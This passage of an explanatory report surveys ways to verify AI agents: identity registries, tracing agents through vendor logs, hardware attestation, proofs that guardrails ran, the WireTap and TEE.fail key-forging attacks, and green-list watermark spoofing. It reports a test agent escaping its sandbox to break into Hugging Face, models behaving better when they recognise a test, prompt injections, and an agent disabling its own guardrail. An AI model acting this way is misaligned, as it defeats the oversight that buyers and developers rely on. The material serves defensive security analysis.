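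These results come from a simulation in which the same process ran the agent and inspected it, so it did not test whether a suspicious outsider would be convinced. The system also inspected only the setup of the first agent to receive a request, not the setups of agents the request reached later, such as sub-agents. Each organisation draws up its own list of approved models, so a dishonest organisation can approve a model that cheats.

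### Cheap names and the value of a reputation

A chain that ends at Ana's bank leads to someone a shop can sue. Many proposed identities lead only to a key with a record of past behaviour, and anyone can create a new key for free. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for identifying agents on open networks, assumes that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost.

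Suppose a seller's good record lets it charge $20 more per laptop, and it sells ten a month. If it cheats and starts again under a new name, it loses $200 a month until it has rebuilt its record. If that takes ten months, the old name is worth about $2,000. The seller would then lose money by stealing a single payment of $1,000, but it would profit from stealing three on the same day and disappearing. The old name has value only because buyers pay newcomers less, so honest newcomers also give up $2,000 while they build a record.

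A deposit spares them most of this cost. A seller might place $5,000 with a third party, who compensates cheated buyers and returns the rest when the seller leaves. An honest seller loses little more than the interest, while a cheat can lose the whole sum. But the deposit has to exceed the total value of the seller's undelivered orders. Otherwise the seller could keep all the payments at once and still profit. Somebody must also decide whether a laptop arrived, and buyers may lie about that too. Ramil and colleagues' framework likewise commits collateral to an agent's actions in advance.

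A registry can make names scarce instead. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes one modelled on domain name registration, in which a physical device backs at most one identity in a registry's namespace. The device contains a key that its manufacturer has certified and that nobody should be able to extract. Identities are permanent, and the registry never reassigns them. Drake sorts agents into five tiers by their hardware. Agents with a security chip in the computer come first, followed by those with a smart card or USB security key. Agents with only a software key come last and have to earn their reputation. A financial service might accept only the top two tiers.

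Hardware would stop someone from creating a million identities for free, but it does much less to prevent theft on the scale of a laptop order. If a USB key costs $30, a hundred identities cost $3,000, and a swindler who steals $1,000 with each takes in $100,000. Many agents also run on rented cloud machines, where the security chip is software, and Drake acknowledges that whoever controls the underlying machine can make as many of these chips as they like.

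The registry doesn't necessarily identify an operator either. Drake's proposal allows for human operators but does not require them, and he compares the registry to an office for birth certificates rather than a police department. A shop could therefore learn that it is dealing with the same device as last month and still have nobody to sue. Drake is the draft's only author and works for 1id.com, a company that enrols agents under the scheme. The draft was due to expire on 16 October 2026.

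### Tracing an agent that shows no ID

A harmful agent may show no credentials. In 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test, but nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a way of finding the account behind an agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers.

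Suppose an agent is harassing a shop's support staff. An authorised investigator, perhaps from the police, replies to it with a message containing an unusual reference code. The agent passes the message to its model, and the model's vendor logs the code next to an account number. The investigator gives the vendor the code and the approximate time, and the vendor searches the sessions that were active then. In the experiments, this search recovered every code planted in a conversation.

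An operator who rewrites incoming messages can destroy the code without noticing it. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues plant patterns of writing instead, such as an angry tone. They listed 30 patterns for conversations. The investigator secretly picks five, which allows 142,506 combinations, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain at least three of the five. This method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. For web pages, with different patterns and a threshold of four out of five, it found 96.9% of the marked pages and wrongly matched 10.6% of the others. The marked pages were longer, which may have made them easier to find.

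A false match rate of 1.5% is high for this purpose. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, about 150 innocent ones would match. With nine planted patterns and a threshold of six, that number would fall to about 20, but the investigator would find the right conversation only 79% of the time. The investigator could repeat the test with five new patterns, although an innocent conversation that happens to contain many of the 30 may well match again. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list of candidates for review. They also used synthetic conversations. An operator who knew the list of patterns and rewrote messages to remove them cut the success rate to about a fifth. In a related test, such rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which an agent may need for its task.

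A watermark or fingerprint can't replace this search if it identifies only the model. When 100,000 accounts use the same model, their agents' messages all carry the same mark, which identifies the vendor but not the account. Only the vendor's records connect a session to an account, so Chocron and colleagues send a signal into those records instead of reading one from the agent's output. A vendor could give each account its own watermark, and Chan and colleagues suggest putting IDs into watermarks, but they doubt that the marks would survive a user's attempts to remove them. An agent that only clicks buttons or fills in a quantity also produces too little text to carry a watermark.

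The search finds nothing if the operator runs the model on their own machines. If it finds an account, the vendor can close the account immediately, but the name on it is only as reliable as the vendor's checks at sign-up.

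## An agent that proves what software it runs

If the laptop never arrives, the buyer can pursue an accountable operator. The buyer would be better off knowing beforehand what the merchant's agent will do with the money, and might learn that from the agent's software. But the buyer can't inspect the machine it runs on, so the merchant could publish one program and run another. Remote attestation addresses this problem by having the machine's hardware sign a report on the program loaded in an enclave.

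### How remote attestation works

Suppose the merchant runs its agent in an enclave on a rented cloud server. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the procedure depends on secret numbers the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory, which the chip uses to derive a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

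When the server loads the merchant's software, it measures (hashes) each layer before that layer starts, from the firmware to the agent program. The software in the enclave also generates a new key pair each time it starts.

The buying agent now sends a newly chosen nonce as a challenge. The chip puts the nonce, the measurements and the enclave's new public key into a report and signs it. The buying agent checks the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD. (For Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the chain ends at Amazon.) It then checks that the nonce is its own and that the measurements match those of the program it expects. If these checks pass, it uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted connection that only the software described in the report can read.

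Without the nonce, the merchant could replace the approved program today and present a report saved last month. Without the enclave's public key, the merchant could forward the challenge to another enclave running the approved program, return that enclave's report, and handle the order with different software.

The measurements describe the software as it was when it was loaded. Trask and colleagues point out that if the enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report. Enclave software must therefore exclude remote login. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a further safeguard, in which the operating system logs the hashes of files it opens later and protects the log against undetected changes.

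The buyer still has to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is secret. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining risk as collusion, since deceiving a customer would require both the chip maker and the cloud company. That risk seems acceptable for a laptop order, unless someone has extracted a chip's signing key and can use it to forge reports.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what goes into and comes out of an agent and blocks whatever breaks its rules. A developer can claim that an agent has one, but a user who chats with the agent on Telegram can't verify this. The developer could let users check by publishing the whole agent, but its instructions may be a trade secret. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing only the guardrail and a wrapper program that contains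 it.

The enclave loads and measures the wrapper first. It receives the private agent afterwards as secret input, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent. The wrapper carries every message between the agent and the outside world, and in the version Jin and colleagues built, it is also the agent's only route to a language model. The wrapper can therefore apply the guardrail to the agent's inputs, answers and requests to use tools.

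Once the wrapper has a response *r* to the user's question *x*, it computes

$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

and asks the hardware for a signed report containing *d* and the wrapper's measurement. The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, recomputes *d* from the conversation, and compares both with the report. If they match, this response to this question came from an agent running under this guardrail.

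Jin and colleagues tested the design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and talks to people on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification failed every time, as it should. The guardrail and the agent's responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server, with a typical response taking 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost roughly $140 a month ($0.192 an hour), compared with $7.50 a month ($0.0104 an hour) for a small one without an enclave.

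In the Telegram version, the agent itself requests the report, and the hash covers only the response. The user can verify that "Yes, it's in stock" passed the guardrail, but not which laptop the question was about. To rely on a short answer, the user needs the hash to cover the question too.

### What the report doesn't prove

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety. A message that the guardrail wrongly passes comes with the same valid report as any other. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The other guardrail they tried, Loki, which checks claims against web searches, caught 81% of the non-factual cases.

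A valid report isn't evidence that the developer is honest either. The guardrail has to be public so that users can recognise its measurement, but this lets a malicious developer run it in private and reword a misleading answer until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and can still prove that its guardrail ran.

The private agent may also be able to get around the guardrail. It runs inside the same enclave as the wrapper, and OpenClaw is built to execute code. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands there, the agent could disable the guardrail after the hardware had measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest admitting only agents that consist of prompts, which can't execute anything by themselves.

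Finally, the report doesn't cover services outside the enclave. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through a company called OpenRouter. The report therefore shows that the wrapper was programmed to ask OpenRouter for Llama Guard's verdict and act on the reply, but it can't show that Llama Guard produced the reply. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such services. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares ways of proving what an agent did and concludes that no single one is enough for agents that call a model through an outside service.

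Few users could judge a guardrail from its code, so Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand one that researchers regard as best practice. This would rule out useless guardrails, but dishonest developers would also know which guardrail to practise bypassing.

### One report for the whole agent

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs both the agent and its model in protected hardware and covers them in one report. In the paper's example, an agent that checks a company's financial records uses an outside supplier's language model, the company's own adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model), a fraud-scoring service, and a second agent that finds documents. Replacing any of these could change what the agent does, so measuring only the agent's code isn't enough.

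The user first checks the platform and needs to do this only once. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold an operating system and many agents. The model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) that can produce its own attestation. The virtual machine's report contains the user's nonce, the hash of a key for encrypting later messages and the hash of the GPU's report, which ties the GPU to the virtual machine.

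Omega then loads the agent's code, model, adapter and policy, and stores a hash of each. The policy sets which tools and other agents the agent may contact, and what it may ask of them. With each request, the user sends a new nonce and a policy of their own. When the agent has finished, Omega hashes the request, the user's policy and the result, and issues a report that combines these hashes with the stored ones. If a merchant switched to a cheaper model, the report would contain a different model hash.

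Tools are harder to cover. Bodea and colleagues want every tool measured before it can influence the agent, which is possible if the tool's server can produce an attestation, but many web services can't. For those, the user presumably has to rely on the policy, which lists the permitted services, and on a log of the agent's calls that Omega returns with the result. An agent at another company needs its own report. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists attestation across chains of agents among the open problems.

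In the prototype, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can store most of these results, and each later request then adds about 0.2 seconds for its input and output. On a set of web tasks such as shopping and managing accounts, each step of an agent's work took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers, which give no protection against the cloud company, but 5% to 20% less time than when each agent had its own confidential virtual machine. These comparisons leave out the time for computing measurements. The prototype also lacked the planned hardware barriers between agents and the rest of Omega, which the researchers estimate would add at most 0.03%. They switched off the measured start-up for the tests.

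Ordinary code outside the agent enforces the policy, so misleading the model doesn't let an attacker bypass it. In one test, a user asked for a guitar, and planted text told the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. Attacks of this type succeeded 90% of the time without a policy and never succeeded with one that allowed only one purchase. Across five types of attack, the success rate fell from about 98% to zero, although for one type the policy worked by asking the user to confirm the action.

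Bodea and colleagues wrote a suitable policy for each type of attack, so these results don't show how well a policy would work against an attack its author hadn't foreseen. Even when the policy stopped an attack, the model didn't always complete the task. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of requests when there was no attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under attack with the policy in force.

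### When the code is secret

To find out what program a measurement stands for, a buyer can build the program from its published source code, compute the hash and compare it with the measurement. This requires a reproducible build, one that always turns the same source code into exactly the same file. Ordinary build tools don't guarantee this. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes enclaves for services that relay requests to language models, a measurement identifies good code only if it leads back to audited source that others can rebuild.

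The merchant may have good reasons not to publish its agent's code. The code might contain the lowest price the agent may accept, for example, and a buyer who knew that price would offer exactly that. But if the merchant supplies only the expected measurement, the buyer learns only that the merchant is running the program it said it was running. Imamura writes that such a buyer can confirm only that "something with this digest is running".

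He proposes that two public programs, a builder and an auditor, handle the secret code on the buyer's behalf, each in an enclave. The merchant gives both programs its source code. The builder compiles it and signs a report that source code with hash *S* yields a program with measurement *P*. The auditor runs a set of tests on it and signs a report of the results for source code with hash *S*. Later, the merchant's agent attests that it is running a program with measurement *P*.

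The buyer can now connect the running program to the test results without seeing the agent's code. If the merchant submits honest code to the auditor and dishonest code to the builder, the two source hashes differ. If the merchant has honest code audited and built but runs something else, the agent's measurement doesn't match *P*. The buyer needs to recognize only two measurements, those of the builder and the auditor, and can compute both because these programs are public.

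How much this is worth depends on the audit. If the auditor checked a mathematical proof that the program never sends a payment twice, the result holds for every possible order, given the proof's assumptions. If the auditor tested the program with random inputs, the result means only that nothing failed during the test. A merchant can also commission many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises buyers to specify in advance which audit they require. An AI system could check the code for fraud, but its instructions would be public, and a merchant might plant comments in the code to mislead it.

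In a small trial, Imamura checked the syntax of a Python script in an enclave, ran a standard security scanner on it, and produced a signed report of the results. The trial didn't include the builder or a running agent. He recommends that a neutral company host the enclaves, because a merchant with physical access to the hardware would have a motive and an opportunity to forge the reports.

### Testing a secret model

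A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than conventional source code, and rebuilding the program doesn't make those numbers easier to understand. An auditor can still test the model's answers. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put a model and a set of test questions into an enclave, which publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. A second enclave later runs the model for users. It won't start if the model's hash is different, and with each answer it signs a report linking that answer to the audited model and its score.

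Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. The model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Amazon's enclaves had no access to a GPU, so the model produced fewer than two words a second. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The researchers expect that GPUs with built-in protection would reduce this difference to about fivefold.

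Trask and colleagues used such a GPU to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The test questions came from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and had to stay hidden from Google, while Google wanted to keep the model secret. The non-profit AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The design lets each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only harmless public functions. Gemini depended on too many of Google's private functions for this check to work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, but AVERI accepted the test anyway. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google in several places, although the enclave was meant to make that unnecessary.

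### From a program that ran to an agent that cooperates

Attestation can provide good evidence of cooperation if the program is a short fixed rule. Suppose a program controls the payment for the laptop. It releases $1,000 to the merchant when the courier confirms delivery, and returns the money to the buyer if no confirmation arrives within 14 days. The buyer can read the whole program and work out what it does in every case. Attestation then establishes that this program controls the money, and its behavior follows from its code. Two agents running rules this simple could make their choices depend on each other's code.

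The buyer still depends on things outside the program. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that a trusted computer can guarantee which website a program's data came from, but not that the data is correct. If the courier wrongly reports a delivery, the program pays the merchant. Whoever hosts an enclave can also switch it off, according to Trask and colleagues, so a merchant who hosts this one could block the refund. It would be safer to leave the money with a payment company that refunds it after 14 days unless the program has signed a release.

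The same reasoning fails for an agent that lets a language model decide what to do. Even if the buyer has the model's weights and the agent's instructions, nobody can tell from them how the agent will treat a particular order. The buyer could test a copy of the agent. If the copy ships the laptop in all 1,000 simulated orders, the buyer can be 95% confident that the agent cheats in fewer than 0.3% of orders like those. But the real order may differ from the simulated ones in a way that matters, such as a higher price or a message to the agent that the shop is about to close down. The model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

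Forough and colleagues see this as a basic difference between agents and ordinary online services. Code fixes the logic of an ordinary service in advance, whereas data that an agent reads can change what it does next. They cite a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, leak private data without any action by the user. The email didn't alter Copilot's program, so a measurement of the program would have been the same before and after. An attacker doesn't have to be involved, since the merchant can write instructions to cheat and run them on genuine hardware. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an enclave executes whatever code it receives, and that attestation can't establish that the intent behind the code is legitimate.

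A more promising arrangement is to let the model talk to customers while fixed code controls the money. Omega's limit on purchases works this way. If the agent has no other way to buy things, the limit holds whatever the model decides, so a buyer who has checked the policy and the attestation can rely on it. For a merchant, the fixed code could return the payment automatically if the courier hasn't collected the laptop within three days. A guardrail that stops the agent from making false promises wouldn't be enough, because the merchant could still fail to send the laptop.

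## Forged hardware attestations: WireTap and TEE.fail

An attestation can be trusted only while the key that signs it stays secret. In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that read or alter an enclave's memory from outside the processor. With two of these, WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers recovered Intel attestation keys from working servers. Someone who has such a key can sign a false report that a trustworthy program in an enclave is holding the buyer's $1,000, while a different program running outside any enclave sends the money to the merchant.

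### Why encrypted memory can reveal a key

A processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory chips, which it reaches over a set of wires called the memory bus. It encrypts an enclave's data before sending it over the bus, so someone who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. But on current server processors this encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

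An observer can therefore learn data without decrypting it. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at an address. The observer sees one of two ciphertexts there, and once they know which one means "yes", they can read every later answer. A signing key has too many possible values to recognise whole, but software processes it in small pieces, each with few possible values.

Intel's first enclaves, on personal computers, avoided this weakness by mixing a fresh number into the encryption at every write, so repeated data looked different each time. *Obelix* (2025), a paper on defending enclaves against such leaks, explains that the processor has to keep track of these numbers, which is feasible for a small protected memory but not for gigabytes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write that the change to deterministic encryption let Intel raise the limit on protected memory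 from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated to them that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

### What the researchers forged

On 30 September 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves in servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to Phala, a cloud network that the team used as a test case, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took less than 45 minutes. An employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the team then forged reports that Intel's own verification software accepted. The team used one of them to join the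 test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted, and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

Four weeks later the same group published TEE.fail, which extends the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX, the technology behind confidential virtual machines. The equipment again cost under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues contrast this with the figure of about $170,000 in an earlier paper, Lee, Jung and colleagues' *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, and say that a hobbyist could carry out the new attack. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an owner has both. The Ritual employee says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

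The server had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", when the researchers took its key, and reports forged with that key had the same status. One forged report passed Intel's check even though its measurements were nonsense. A buyer who compared measurements would have noticed, but a forger could just as easily have copied in the measurement of the program the buyer expected.

The forged reports also undermined Nvidia's attestation for AI chips. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an Nvidia chip in another computer and presented it as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's check. Omega uses a hash to tie a graphics processor to its virtual machine, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker can forge the virtual machine's report. A merchant could use the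 same method to claim that an audited model was handling orders while actually running a cheaper or less trustworthy one.

The result on AMD's processors was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys that ordinary software was using inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide ciphertext from other software on the server. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. This is still serious for an agent, because someone who steals the private key that its enclave generated can deceive a buyer without forging a report, by answering from another machine and showing the enclave's genuine one.

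The third attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It uses a device that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, whereas this device can silently redirect the processor to the wrong part of memory, which lets an attacker alter protected data or restore old data. The attack works on DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News (2025).

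### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves aren't designed to stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but this mode doesn't prevent eavesdropping on the memory bus. Intel kept the same position in its own *TEE.fail* (2025).

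The reply is reasonable when a neutral company holds the machine. If the merchant rents a server in one of Google's data centres, they would have to get a device past armed guards and biometric locks and attach it to the right server unnoticed. A dishonest technician could do it more easily, but would be unlikely to risk prison over one laptop. If the enclave controlled millions of dollars, bribing the technician might be profitable.

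Chip makers rely on a machine's operator for physical security, but many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the threat model and actual use. If a merchant owns the machine, a buyer who asked for an attestation because it didn't trust the merchant has to trust the merchant not to open the case. The equipment for the attack costs less than a laptop, and the key it yields can sign any number of reports. One of the targets Chuang and colleagues chose was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could see other people's trades in advance and profit from them without being detected. Secret Network reassured its users that the WireTap attack requires physical access to a machine, which everyone who runs one of the network's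 machines at home or in an office has.

Renting from a guarded data centre protects the buyer only if the buyer can verify that the agent runs there. An attacker can extract the key from a server he owns, run his agent anywhere, and claim that it runs at Google. The buyer can't disprove this with an ordinary Intel report, because it doesn't state where the machine is. The Ritual employee points out that Google publishes the firmware its virtual machines start with, so anyone can load it on their own server and obtain a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

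The chip makers' excuse doesn't cover an attack published in May 2026. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to recover the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation keys. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and firmware, which AMD's design explicitly assumes an attacker may have. With the secret, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest update doesn't protect a buyer. Physical security doesn't help either, because an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can carry out the attack without touching the machine. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, and make no claim about later ones. A cautious buyer can refuse reports from that generation.

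### Revoking a stolen key

If a chip maker learns that a key has been stolen, it can revoke the key, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject reports signed with it. But the chip maker may not learn of the theft, because forged reports carry valid signatures and the thief has no reason to disclose it. Buyers could check whether a suspicious number of sellers use reports signed with the same processor's key, but this would also flag honest sellers who share a large cloud server, and it could miss a thief who uses the key sparingly.

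The chip maker could instead revoke every key that someone might have stolen. For Intel, this would mean cutting off four generations of server processors, nearly all of them run by honest operators. Software flaws allow a better option, because the chip maker can release a fix and verifiers can then demand proof that a machine has installed it. No such fix exists for the memory-bus attacks. Even for software flaws, the process has been slow. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022 vulnerable machines kept their trusted status months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

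Sakurai suggests that the organisation running a machine should vouch for it separately and be able to revoke that endorsement immediately, without waiting for the chip maker to process a report. The owner of an Intel server can also reset it to factory settings, which gives the machine a new identity and invalidates statements about the old one. This helps a company that buys a second-hand server, since the previous owner may have kept a copy of the key. It doesn't stop an owner who wants to forge reports, because they can extract a key again after the reset.

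### Proving who holds the machine

Most of the work since the attacks has gone into showing buyers who controls a machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft dated 23 July, sets out Intel's version. Each machine has an identifier that also appears in Intel's certificate for the machine's attestation key. A cloud company signs a statement that it owns the machine with that identifier. The buying agent checks the attestation as usual, then looks for the identifier from Intel's certificate in the cloud company's statement.

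This catches the cheat with the server in his garage. He can put anything in his reports, but he has to sign them with the key he stole, and Intel's certificate ties that key to the garage server, which no cloud company has claimed. To pass, he would need a key from a machine inside the data centre.

Sakurai proposes a similar scheme that also covers AMD and Arm processors and lets any organisation issue the statements. In tests on rented Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai had no Arm hardware and used an emulator instead. An older AMD mechanism gives registered cloud companies their own signing keys, but other organisations can't readily use it. Another approach identifies the data centre through a separate security chip, or a software version of one. That chip's report alone takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the approach gives attackers a second chip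 to target.

None of these schemes proves that a machine is physically safe. A statement of ownership shows who claims the machine, and a merchant could truthfully sign one for a server in his own garage. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines and leaves the organisation to ensure this. The statement helps the buyer only if the buyer already trusts the signer to guard a server and the signer wouldn't gain by cheating.

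Few hosts could provide such a statement when the Ritual employee compared them in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft signed for machines in their own clouds. Google did so for a service that runs customers' programs in a restricted form, but not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, although it was reportedly working on this. Smaller hosts such as OVH signed nothing, so a report from one of their servers looked the same as one from a machine in an attacker's possession. Intel's scheme would let them sign too, but its tools are at an early stage. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a program for preparing the statements, but the program could so far only read out the identifiers.

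Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its host says it is. The host doesn't have to sign anything, but somebody has to check every processor, which would be impractical for millions of agents. The alliance's planned technical checks were not yet running.

### Approved operators

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks require further permission before admitting a machine as a trusted member. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them. Phala responded that its master key had been safe because only approved operators could hold it. Secret Network now lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join automatically, since Microsoft vouches for their location. Any other machine must be on an approved list or be admitted by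 a vote.

The buying agent therefore still has to decide which organisation to trust, a decision that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. A merchant can't earn that trust by sending a better report from its own server. It has to rent from a host that buyers recognise, and the buyer then has to trust the host as well as the chip maker. This is still better than trusting the merchant, because the host has no stake in a laptop order and the attestation makes it hard for the merchant to replace the program that controls the payment. But the host itself may be able to interfere. The Ritual employee thinks Google, for example, could insert a back door into its virtual machines through start-up data that it doesn't sign.

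Using several hosts reduces this risk. Suppose three copies of the payment program run at three cloud companies, and the bank releases the money only if at least two copies approve. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is about 0.03%. Storing a secret on several machines makes it less safe, however, because a thief needs to break into only one of them. A merchant who wants to hide the lowest price its agent will accept should therefore keep that number on one machine, even if the payment program runs on three.

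## The green-list watermark and how it was spoofed

A watermark needs no special hardware because it is in the words an agent writes. Suppose a merchant sends a buying agent a long offer for a laptop and claims that a well-regarded language model wrote it. If the model's vendor watermarks everything the model writes, the vendor can test the offer for the watermark, which gives the buying agent some evidence for the claim.

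*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-studied watermark for text. Most later attacks on watermarks have targeted it or a variant of it.

### How the watermark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its vocabulary typically has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit. Ordinary software turns the logits into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The watermark changes the logits before the draw, so the vendor doesn't have to retrain the model.

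The software computes a hash from a secret key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens. It uses the hash to seed a random number generator, which puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a green list and the rest on a red list. The lists depend only on the key and those preceding tokens, so "laptop" may be green after "new" and red after "this". The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and samples the next token as usual.

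Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight in the draw by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "laptop" and "computer" each have a probability of 50% and only "laptop" is green, its probability rises to 88%. But after "Barack" the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore affects the text mainly where several tokens are likely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that never uses red tokens, but it would rule out "Obama" whenever that token is red.

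### Counting the green tokens

Testing a text doesn't require the model. Whoever has the key can recompute the green list at each position and count how many tokens are green. A writer who doesn't know the lists will hit green with about a fraction γ of their tokens. The test measures how far the actual count lies above that:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{green}} - \gamma L}{\sqrt{L\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $n_{\text{green}}$ is the number of green tokens, *L* is the length of the text in tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in text without the watermark. Suppose an offer has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 90 tokens are green. The expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6.1, so *z* is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. Unwatermarked text would score that high less than one time in a billion.

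Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked when *z* is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. With γ at 0.25, a 200-token text then needs at least 75 green tokens. They generated roughly 500 news texts of this length with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. At the same γ, the test found the watermark in 99.4% of texts with δ at 2, but in only 73% with δ at 1. It classified none of the human texts used for comparison as watermarked.

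The score grows with the square root of the text's length. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a text needs more than 75 tokens to pass the test. "Yes, it's in stock" is too short to carry a usable watermark, however strongly the vendor biases the choice of tokens. In most of the texts the test missed, the model had little choice, for example because it was repeating a passage from its training data or filling in a template of dates and times. A laptop offer full of model numbers and prices would probably have the same problem, so it would need to be longer than ordinary prose to pass.

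A more basic difficulty is that this watermark, unlike a digital signature, uses the same key for making and checking. Anyone who has the key can forge the watermark by adding δ to the scores of the green tokens in their own model. Some later designs separate making from checking. But a vendor that uses the green list has to keep the key secret and run the test for others, so the buying agent has to send the offer to the vendor and trust the reply.

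### Learning the lists from ordinary answers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw that keeping the key secret might not be enough, because an attacker could collect watermarked text and record which tokens follow which. If "quickly" follows "ship" much more often than in normal English, it is probably green after "ship". They estimated that a complete table requires $|V|^{1+h}$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and *h* is the number of preceding tokens in the hash. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens if the hash uses one preceding token, and about 6 billion billion if it uses three.

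Using more preceding tokens makes the watermark easier to remove, because changing one word then scrambles the lists for several words after it. Kirchenbauer's group later recommended a compromise called SelfHash. It hashes three preceding tokens and the candidate for the next one, but the green list depends only on the candidate and whichever of the four has the smallest hash. Other researchers considered this version safe from spoofing.

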